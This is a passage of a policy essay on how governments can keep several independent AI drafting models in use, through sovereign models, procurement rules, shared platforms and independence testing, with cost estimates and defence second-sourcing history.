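chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

| Second drafter | How often it misses | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
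|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading vendor | 30% | 0.8 | 25.8% |
| Public model | 50% | 0.6 | 28.7% |
| Public model | 50% | 0.3 | 21.9% |
| Public model | 50% | 0 | 15% |

The public model in this example misses the option in half of all cases, but it still beats the second vendor's model if its correlation with the first vendor's is below about 0.47. A government that tries to catch up with the leading models by copying their data and training on their outputs may gain accuracy but lose this advantage. The miss rates here are invented, so anyone considering Apertus or a Korean model as a second drafter would need to measure the real ones on past rules.

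A public drafter also helps the official less when its drafts are poor. Suppose the vendor at 10 faces a public drafter that always proposes 5, but correcting the errors in the public draft is as burdensome for the official as accepting a rule 2 steps away. The vendor can then win by offering 7. This is better for the official than 8, the result when the vendor was alone, and the vendor's rent falls from 3 to 2. If correcting the draft is as burdensome as accepting a rule 3 steps away, the official gains nothing from the public drafter, because the fallback at 2 is just as good.

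Officials never adopt the public draft in this example, but it still improves the rule. Counting how often they adopt public drafts would understate the drafts' value. But the vendor holds back only if it expects officials to read the public draft, and it can go back to offering 8 if it learns that nobody does.

### Whether anyone uses them

Apertus has passed four million downloads, and its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived versions. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, and the cantonal migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in several languages. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that trains the model, also describes a Basel news outlet that uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

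These are good uses of a model that an institution can run on its own computers, but translation doesn't give an official a choice between drafts. The newsroom tool is closer to what that official needs, since it could find an objection from years ago that a new bill ignores.

South Korea has gone further in giving officials access to AI models. Its shared government platform began a trial in November 2025 and offers models to ministries and local authorities through two companies, Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud. The news site iNews24 published the list of models in October 2026, in *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니* (서, 2026). Of the 11 entries, seven are foreign and four are Korean, from Upstage, LG, Samsung and Naver.

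The list is less varied than it looks. OpenAI's open-weight model appears twice, once for each company, and three entries come from Google's Gemma, so there are at most eight separate families. That is still far more than a typical agency has. The list includes models from two current finalists, Upstage and LG, but not from Motif. It also includes one from Naver, which the government had excluded from the contest.

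An industry source told iNews24 that providers offer several models because different ones suit writing, summarising, searching and translating. That is sensible, but if each task goes to the model that does it best, an official who needs a rule drafted will still get only one draft. The simplest improvement would be a button that sends the same request to a model from a second family. The seven foreign entries that critics complained about are an advantage here, because an official who pairs a Korean draft with an American one probably gets more variety than one who pairs two Korean drafts.

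Demand for sovereign models could also disappear when a better model arrives. The Korean government plans a separate programme to develop a frontier model. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public institutions to prefer that model if it succeeds, and he doubts that the sovereign model project would still be needed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He would be right if officials used only one model at a time, but an agency that wants two drafts could use the frontier model for one and an older Korean model for the other.

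The government also plans to create demand through a free AI service for the public. According to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*, the service must use Korean models for at least 80 percent of its work, and bidders score higher if they use a larger share. They may use foreign models only where no Korean model can replace them. The quota guarantees domestic developers some users, but if it pushed out nearly all foreign models, it would also reduce the variety of answers people see.

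### A state drafter that agrees with the government

Public control may give the government of the day influence over the drafts. Whether that harms a chooser depends on who is choosing. Suppose parliament's ideal is 5, the government's is 9, the leading vendor's is 10 and the fallback is 2. If the state's model follows the government, parliament has drafters at 10 and 9 and ends up with 8, the same result as with the vendor alone. But a minister whose ideal is 9 would get exactly the draft they want from the state's model. Ministries might therefore be happy with a public drafter that does nothing for the legislature, the courts or the people subject to the rule.

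A government wouldn't need to give political instructions to have this effect. If a ministry decides every six months which developers keep their computing power, those developers have good reason to avoid embarrassing it. The Korean contest shows how much discretion such a ministry can have. After the first round, it changed the rules to admit another team. In the second round, 35 points depended on expert opinions about matters such as development strategy and wider impact. Motif asked for its detailed scores and the reasons behind the expert ratings. The ministry said that it had withheld some details to avoid harming the companies, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. The dispute wasn't about political bias, but a ministry could use the same discretion to favor developers whose models wrote drafts friendlier to it.

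The best reply is that a state model is dangerous mainly when it replaces other drafters. If parliament can also use a drafter at 4, competition brings the result back to 5, even with the state's model at 9. Having universities run the model, as they do with Apertus, also puts some distance between it and ministers. Multi-year funding from a body that doesn't use the drafts would add more distance.

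Publishing the weights and training data is a further protection. An opposition party can run the same model without the government's instructions and compare the results, and researchers can look for material that the developers removed. But openness helps much less with material that was never in the training data. If a country's official archives contain little from track workers, a fully open model trained on them may overlook those workers even if no one interfered.

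Commercial control has the same weakness, and vendors disclose less. A public drafter can be useful without being neutral, but its slant has to differ from those of the other drafters, and officials can't assume that it does without checking. For example, a ministry that favours the AI industry could fund a model whose drafts on AI regulation lean the same way as those from the industry's own models.

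### One large model or many small ones

Small national budgets are hard to defend if they produce models that nobody wants. Kan and colleagues give the most encouraging example of a competitive model built on a small budget. Motif had raised only $17 million, and the computing for its Motif 3 model, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. Motif 3 scored higher than the best American open models they compared it with, and they conclude that any major country could afford something similar.

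That figure doesn't include staff or data, and an index score is a poor guide to how well a model writes long drafts. Some people also suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The same report puts the cost of computing for each of the three remaining teams at about 40 billion won for six months, or roughly $30 million. By this measure, half a year of support for one finalist costs twice as much as the computing for the strongest model in the contest.

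The Korean government has nevertheless decided that competition between small teams won't reach the frontier. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a new project from 2027, ten times the contest's budget. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and the rest for training data. The state would take an equity stake, possibly in a single company that brings together the country's leading developers. According to the vice minister, the teams themselves said they would need to pool resources to compete at that level.

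Pooling would improve the best Korean model but could leave Korean officials with one domestic source of drafts instead of several. The loss of variety may be smaller than this suggests, because the teams already share much of their Korean data. The two finalists, due to be chosen in February, can also stay out of the new project and adapt their own models for particular industries. The bigger change is in control, because the state would own part of the developer that supplies its drafts. That makes it more important for officials to keep using other models as well.

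Smaller countries could instead build a model together. *Public AI* recommends this because most national programmes can't compete at the frontier alone. If ten countries paid for one new base model and each adapted it, their officials could draft with a model that has a different origin, whereas fine-tuning Qwen separately would only give them local versions of a model that was already available. All ten countries would share the new model's omissions, so their officials would still need a vendor's draft to compare with its draft.

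Countries already share the work of building models without a treaty. Swiss institutions trained Apertus, and AI Singapore used it as the base for one version of SEA-LION. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the team chose it because they could see exactly what data its developers had used. The Swiss paid to train the base model, which is the expensive part, and Singapore paid only for the regional training. This costs Singapore about as much as building on Qwen, but it gives the region one more independent source of drafts. The arrangement is fragile because Singapore has no say in whether the Swiss continue. In a formal joint project, the countries could share both the cost and that decision.

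Europe's largest answer to the problem of scale is a plan for up to seven *gigafactories*, which are very large AI computing centres. The EU opened the call for bids in July 2026. It and the member states hope to raise more than €10 billion in public money and expect another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that the EU would provide €5 billion and France €100 million. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, and that the chips would still be American.

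American chips matter for security of supply but have no obvious effect on what a draft leaves out. Who gets to use the computers, and for what, matters much more. The centres could train a new European base model on court records, parliamentary debates and union archives in two dozen languages. They could equally spend years fine-tuning Qwen or running commercial models for European customers, in which case the €30 billion would add no new drafter.

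The EU could prevent that by attaching conditions to computing time, which *Public AI* recommends for public resources in general. It could reserve part of each centre for developers that train new base models and require them to publish which other models they learned from. It could also give priority to text that existing models lack. South Korea's experience with Naver suggests that the EU should settle which borrowed parts are acceptable before developers start work.

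## Can procurement rules keep several independent vendors in use?

Governments can attach conditions to the AI they buy as well as to the AI they fund. A purchasing rule could keep several drafters within an official's reach even when using one would be cheaper and easier. The possible rules differ greatly in strength:

| Rule | What the agency has | What the chooser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Portability and exit rights | One vendor, and the right to take its data and custom work elsewhere | A way out of a bad contract, but no second draft |
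| Several vendors on a framework contract | Terms already agreed with several vendors | A second draft after some delay, once staff have ordered and installed another system |
| Several vendors in live use | Two or more systems that staff can open today, with access to the same files | A second draft within minutes, if someone asks for it |
| Two unrelated drafts for each important decision | Two systems with different omissions, and a duty to use both | An alternative every time |

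(A *framework contract* fixes terms with several suppliers in advance, so that agencies can order from any of them later without a full new competition.)

Exit rights work much like the right to amend a draft. In the rail-safety example, a lone vendor at 10 gets a rule at 8. Suppose another vendor would offer the official's ideal of 5, but switching is as burdensome for the official as accepting a rule 3 steps from that ideal. The incumbent can then still get 8. If portable data and custom work cut that burden to 1 step, the incumbent has to offer 6 or lose the contract. But the official also has to know that the other vendor would do better, which is hard to tell from a single draft.

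Having two systems available doesn't help much if officials rarely use the second. Suppose each system leaves out an important option in 30 percent of cases, and both leave it out in 15 percent. If officials ask for a second draft one time in five, they will still miss the option in 27 percent of cases. Requiring both drafts every time would reduce that to 15 percent.

### What existing rules require

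The main rule for US civilian agencies is memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). In it, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, warned against costly dependence on a single vendor. The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025.

Contracts must include terms that keep down the cost of switching vendors, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on how to transfer the agency's data and in what format. Agencies may also favour bidders that avoid minimum spending requirements, product tying and exclusive discounts, because these concentrate spending on one vendor.

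These provisions amount to a right to leave a vendor. The memo doesn't require an agency to have a second vendor, let alone a second draft. It replaced a 2024 memo in which the same budget office, OMB, encouraged agencies to support a "diverse, competitive, and resilient" federal market for AI. Vought's memo refers instead to a competitive American market.

The memo also leaves a gap by exempting common commercial products with AI built in. Its own example is a word processor that suggests text, though the memo would probably cover one that people use mainly for its AI. An agency could therefore get its only AI drafting tool as a new feature in office software it already had, without comparing it with another.

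A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, closes part of that gap. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and expressly covers AI-enabled document tools, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Its main purpose is to protect government data. The clause overrides a vendor's standard terms where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

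GSA's March draft of the clause required open and standard data formats and interfaces to prevent lock-in, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The software industry group BSA later asked GSA to revise the portability terms. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. An official can use that power freely only if another drafter is ready to take over, which no clause in one vendor's contract can guarantee.

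The U.S. Senate bill *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would go further by requiring the Defense Department to hold a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data infrastructure or foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). The department would have to give priority to *multi-cloud* technology, which lets data and programs move between cloud providers, unless that was infeasible or dangerous to national security. It would also have to report each year on concentration in the AI market.

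Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, reintroduced the bill in May 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). It was still in committee in December 2025, according to LegisTrack's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, the same vendor could win every competition, and two clouds could host the same model.

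Financial firms in the EU face stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and test their exit plans for services that support critical functions. Before signing a contract for such a service, they must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether they already rely on it or on closely connected providers for other critical services. They must also weigh alternatives, such as using different providers, but a full multi-vendor strategy is optional.

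The act is meant to keep services running, so the ideal backup behaves exactly like the system it replaces. A second drafter that did so would be almost no help to someone choosing between drafts. The part of the act most worth copying is the requirement that a bank check whether two providers are closely connected, even if its contracts name different companies. An agency could check for similar connections between two models.

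### Four Pentagon contracts and one exclusion

The US Defense Department provides the best test so far of buying AI from several vendors. In July 2025, it awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Mintz's *AI Implications In Senate And House Committees' Versions Of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025).

The four vendors were not equally ready to replace one another. Anthropic's models were the first to run on the military's classified networks (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*), so for some classified work the department may at first have had only one usable vendor despite holding four contracts.

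Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. This chronology comes from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

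The government extended the exclusion beyond the military, ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In June, Nextgov/FCW reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

Switching was slow. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but in late October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. They cite press reports that the department was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Some of those reports date from March, so they don't show how much of Claude remained by the deadline.

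M-25-22 wouldn't have made the switch easier. It exempts AI that agencies buy for national security systems, and the contracts were signed before it took effect.

The courts have partly backed the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Two of the three judges found ample support for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according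 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The dispute was about what the military may do with a model, and nobody claimed that Claude's drafts were slanted, but it still has lessons for drafting. Having other vendors under contract probably helped the department, which soon made deals with other AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, concluded that no single private company should be able to set the military's rules. That is also a good reason to keep several vendors in active use before a dispute begins.

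However, excluding a vendor can hurt a chooser who had no part in the decision. Suppose four vendors have ideals of 10, 9, 7 and 4, and an official's ideal is 5. Competition gives the official an outcome of 5. If the government excludes the vendor at 9, nothing changes, but if it excludes the one at 4, the outcome rises to 7. Security reviewers have no reason to consider this, so someone else would have to check how losing a vendor affects the choice of drafts.

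The threat of exclusion may also make the remaining vendors more alike, since each has seen what can happen to a vendor that refuses the government's terms. A military buyer may well need assurance that a supplier won't restrict a system it depends on. But if vendors expected similar treatment over drafts that officials disliked, they would all have reason to make their systems favor the government's views. A legislature or court using the same vendors would then get less independent advice.

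A bipartisan Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for the military's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could show where the Defense Department depends on one vendor, if the final text requires that information.

### Shared platforms with several models

A shared platform makes it much easier to keep several vendors in use, because all the models can share one login, one set of files and much of the security work. South Korea's civil-service platform offers up to eight families of models. GSA opened a US platform, USAi, in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil started that December with only Google's Gemini and added other companies' models later.

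The platform's operator gains some of the power that the drafters lose, because it decides which models to list and which one opens by default. Most busy officials will probably stay with the default. If the operator removes a vendor from the list, every agency that relies on the platform loses access to that vendor.

A private company can also be the gatekeeper. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting, includes language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir, a data analytics company, owns it and licenses it back to the military. An agency with a similar arrangement for drafting would have several models, but one company would control access to them.

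A shared platform can also cause unrelated models to make the same errors. If they all rely on the same search tool, they will all miss whatever it fails to find. Suppose the tool fails to find the document containing a key point in 10 percent of cases. When it does find the document, each of two models independently misses the point 20 percent of the time. Each draft then lacks the point in 28 percent of cases, and both lack it in 13.6 percent. If the models had separate search tools that failed independently, both drafts would lack it in only 7.8 percent.

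Platform operators could easily reduce these problems by choosing the default model at random and giving the two drafters different search tools. They should also be careful with standing instructions, because a single hidden instruction to "focus on compliance costs" would bias every model on the platform in the same way.

### When buyers make models alike

Governments can also reduce variety through the content rules in their contracts. President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave its buyers standard wording for these "unbiased AI principles" on 20 October 2026. Compliance is mandatory,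 but buyers can adapt the wording to each purchase.

GSA's final clause is milder. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first and admit uncertainty. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called unclear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the clause still leaves officials a little room to pressure vendors, but much less than earlier drafts did.

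Requiring accuracy should make models agree more about facts, which is harmless. The risk is that a single buyer decides which judgments count as ideological. Suppose vendors at 10 and 4 compete, and an official whose ideal is 5 gets exactly the rule they want. A government tester then treats any position below 7 as ideological, and the second vendor retrains its model to pass. Both vendors are now above the official's ideal, and the outcome rises to 7. The tester could cause this without any political motive, by treating its own assumptions as neutral.

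The exception for judgments that users request reduces the effect, because an official can still ask for a draft from a rail union's point of view. But officials will see only the points of view that someone thinks to request.

Testing methods involve a similar trade-off. BSA asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed government standards. This would be fairer to vendors, but they could all train their systems toward the same public test. With a secret test, vendors would have to guess what the agency wanted, and they might decide that bland drafts were safest. An agency could reduce these effects by testing for false claims and hidden steering but not for openly stated priorities.

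*Nationality limits* exclude whole groups of possible drafters. M-25-22 makes it policy to buy American AI where the law allows. GSA's March draft banned foreign AI systems and components (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA Contractors*). The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for developers incorporated in the United States (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

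Under the final clause, contractors don't have to pass requirements about foreign control down to fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. Switzerland's Apertus would therefore seem to have an easier path into US agencies than France's Mistral or China's Qwen. The exception favours models with training that officials can inspect, which makes it easier to check whether models are independent.

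There may be good security reasons to exclude a foreign model, and a foreign model isn't necessarily different from an American one. But a nationality limit screens for origin and does nothing to replace the variety it removes. It can also fail to exclude the models it is meant to exclude. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It isn't obvious whether that would include an American company's fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen.

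Resellers cause a different problem. Many contractors sell products built on models they don't own, and a rule that counts contracts would treat two products built on the same developer's model as two drafters. Suppose each product runs on one developer's model, and developers' shares match Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending in 2025. Two products picked at random would then use the same developer's model about 28 percent of the time.

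GSA's consultation showed how hard it is to regulate such chains. The June draft extended its requirements through the whole supply chain, including developers with no direct contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Nvidia objected that publishers of open models couldn't meet these requirements, so the rule would shut their models out, and Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

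In the final clause, GSA limited the requirements to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who made the model. This limit is sensible for protecting data, and it keeps open models available as a source of competing drafts. But an official who wants independent drafts needs to know who made each model and what it was made from, and a developer that doesn't handle government data may have no duty to disclose this.

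### What an independence rule would need

A rule that guarantees two unrelated drafts has to define "unrelated". Separate ownership isn't enough, so vendors would have to disclose how their models came about, and agencies would have to test them:

| What the agency needs to know | What it could reveal | How a vendor could evade the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The base model and its ancestors | Two brands that run on the same model | Train an open-weight model a little further and call it new |
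| Other models whose outputs or judgments shaped the training | Teachers or judges that both drafters share | Buy the outputs through a data supplier and name only the supplier |
| Main datasets and data suppliers | Text that both models learned from, or that both lack | List vague categories such as "web text" |
| Instructions, search tools and documents added for the agency | Omissions that come from the setup | Change the setup after signing |
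| Results of a test on past decisions | Omissions that both drafters share, whatever the cause | Pad the draft or train on the answers |

The product's seller may not have these answers. Harper quotes the Pentagon's guidance that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information. A reseller would therefore need a statement from the developer, and the agency should treat two products as related until it has that statement.

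Developers may also refuse to reveal their data because it is a trade secret or they fear copyright suits. GSA's June draft already exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. As a workable compromise, developers could give the details to an independent laboratory, which would tell agencies only whether two models share a base model, a teacher model or a major dataset.

The test matters more than the vendors' documentation, because two models with no documented connection can still leave out the same people. But even when a pair tests well, it is useful to know whether they share a base model. The test covers only past cases, and two models built on the same base may fail together on a kind of case it didn't include.

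Agencies already have much of the authority they need to test vendors' systems. When they run independent evaluations under memo M-25-22, they must use data they have defined themselves, which the vendor shouldn't have access to. Contracts must also give agencies enough access and time to complete these evaluations, unless the vendor does the testing under close supervision. An agency could use these terms to test each vendor's system on past rules and count its omissions.

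Independence describes a pair of drafters, so no vendor can certify it alone. Four vendors make six pairs, but an agency needs only one set of drafts from each vendor to compare them all. The most useful figure is the share of one drafter's misses that the other catches, because it reflects both how good the second drafter is and how much it differs from the first. If the first drafter misses 100 known points and the second catches 49 of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish the second drafter from one that catches 14, but not from one that catches 42.

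A standard form could make disclosure routine. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states require an AI fact sheet from vendors before awarding or renewing a contract. In the contracts it analyzed from three states, 77 percent of provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency. Agencies evidently reuse much of their contract language, so a few lines about base models in the standard text could spread quickly.

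### How vendors and agencies could get around it

Vendors could pad their drafts. A system that includes every conceivable exemption will catch most of the first drafter's omissions, but an official can't use a 900-page rule. The test should limit length and deduct points for provisions that experts consider irrelevant. Each round of testing also needs new rules to draft, so that vendors can't train on the answers.

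Vendors could change a model after it passes an independence test. Under GSA's clause, a vendor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse. A vendor that replaced its own base model with a rival's might not have to report it, because the change might do none of these things and might even improve its drafts. An independence rule would need to separately require vendors to report any new base model, teacher model or search tool, and then to be tested again.

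A vendor might also deliberately make its drafts differ in ways that don't matter, for example by reordering the sections. Counting important omissions avoids this problem, provided the experts who decide what is important don't work for either vendor.

An agency official who has already chosen a draft can cheat by asking a weak system for a second one, so that the favourite looks better. Agencies should have to choose both systems in advance, based on test results, and keep the losing draft with a short explanation of why it lost. An auditor could then read a random sample of these records to check whether officials had seriously considered the losing drafts.

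An agency could also avoid the rule by claiming that a decision isn't important enough. M-25-22 has a category of *high-impact AI*, whose output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. This is a poor trigger for a drafting rule, because an agency can always say that the official's judgment was the main basis and the AI only helped with the text. A duty that depended on the decision itself would be harder to avoid. For US regulations, the duty could apply whenever AI wrote any substantial part of a rule that goes to the White House for review.

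Sometimes no second vendor will pass, for example when only one system has clearance for a classified subject. The agency could then pair the AI draft with a short alternative written by its own staff or an outside specialist, and report that it used an exemption. A public count of exemptions by subject would show vendors and governments where a new drafter would be most useful.

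## What does it cost to keep an independent drafter?

Adding a drafter could cost an agency a few dollars per draft or cost a government billions a year, depending mainly on whether a suitable model already exists. The three separate expenses are training another model, keeping it near the frontier, and running it and checking its drafts. The drafts will also be weaker if the model's developer is behind.

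### Training a model and keeping it current

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is based on vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate is very uncertain.

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Among smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, an estimated 23 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216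 million, an estimated 12 percent of it on final runs.

A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of those experiments, although Denain and Wu find the evidence from three companies inconclusive. MiniMax, the company that best fits the idea, also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, according to Anthropic. A government that wants an independent drafter would have to give up the savings from training on rivals' answers, but it could still learn from published research.

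Keeping up with the frontier costs more than catching up once, because training runs keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 frontier models. If a programme started with a $490 million run and kept that pace, its third annual run would cost about $2.8 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers, which a small public drafter would need to do far less of.

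Keeping a model at a fixed level of performance is much cheaper than keeping up with the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model that reaches a given level has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A government can therefore save more by accepting a model somewhat behind the frontier than by almost any other decision about the programme.

### Running a second model and reading its drafts

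If the second model already exists, its developer has paid for the training and the agency pays by use. Suppose a system reads a million tokens of background, about 1,500 pages, and produces 300,000 tokens of draft and reasoning. At the list prices of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and OpenAI, one pass would cost:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | One draft |
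|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $20 | $75 | $42.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4 | $15 | $8.50 |

The OpenAI prices are the company's higher rates for long inputs, as of September. OpenAI also adds 10 percent for service that meets US government security rules. A system that works through the file 50 times would cost about $2,100 even with the most expensive model in the table.

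Staff time is the larger expense. At the pace of the debate study, checking 100 disputed claims would take more than 18 hours. If an official's time costs $100 an hour, the checking would cost about 90 times as much as the Claude draft. The agency also has to negotiate a contract, approve the system's security, connect the system to the files and test its independence, none of which is covered by vendors' price lists.

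### When the second vendor is behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Which of the leading vendors is behind depends on the task. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 66 percent on a test of knowledge work, Gemini 4 Carbon 62 percent and GPT-6 Astra 52 percent. On a test of business workflows, Gemini came first with 54 percent, ahead of Claude with 51 percent.

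The official can reject a weaker second draft, so it doesn't have to make the final rule worse. It does harm if the agency has promised the second vendor a share of the decisions and must use that vendor's drafts for them. Otherwise, the agency's main loss is the money it spends on a drafter that catches fewer problems.

### What a second source does to prices

Defence ministries have weighed the cost of a second supplier for decades. Their main worry is that each supplier gets less practice, and practice lowers manufacturing costs. On a "90 percent" learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by 10 percent each time total output doubles. If a buyer splits an order equally between two firms, each makes half as many units, and its last unit costs about 11 percent more than a sole supplier's would. The buyer hopes competition will lower prices by more than that.

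Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, modelled this trade-off. A developer makes the first units under a contract and then bids against a second source for the rest. The developer knows its own costs and the government doesn't, so the developer is tempted to exaggerate them. In the cheapest contracts that get the developer to report truthfully, the government threatens to switch to an even more expensive alternative if the developer reports high costs. A low-cost developer therefore can't safely pretend to have high costs. An agency that would never use its second drafter can't make such a threat.

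Other economists are less hopeful. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, found that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases lowers expected welfare compared with a single supplier. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, which also allows for learning and entry costs, found that splitting orders lowers the expected cost in some cases. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, point out that firms work hard on the original design to win the later production, so splitting production reduces their incentive to innovate.

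Part of this problem doesn't arise in drafting. When one firm builds an engine, the other loses that order, but two AI systems can both draft the same rule, so neither gets less practice. The buyer has to pay for both drafts, but that is easy to accept at $20 each.

Dominy and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, report that a second source tends to pay for itself when experience does little to lower unit costs, start-up costs are low and the order is large. Using an existing AI vendor as the second source fits those conditions well. A new base model has enormous start-up costs, so only a very large number of decisions would justify building one.

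### Two fighter engines

The most successful example is the "Great Engine War" of the 1980s. Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the F-14 and F-15 fighters, and the US Air Force was unhappy with its engine's reliability. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative and made the two companies compete for orders. Over the first four years, it saved nearly 30 percent on buying the engines, about 16 percent on running them and about 21 percent overall, compared with the programme's original estimate. These figures come from *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2007), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress.

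The Air Force had some advantages that other buyers may lack. General Electric kept start-up costs down by adapting an engine it had already developed for a bomber, and the Air Force made both firms commit to prices years ahead. An original estimate is also an imperfect guide to what a lone supplier would have charged.

A competition over the F/A-18's engine went less well. Pratt & Whitney built the engine to General Electric's design, and the net savings were the second lowest of 12 Navy programmes in one comparison. Sullivan noted that the companies did not compete on design. An agency that buys the same base model from two resellers is in a similar position.

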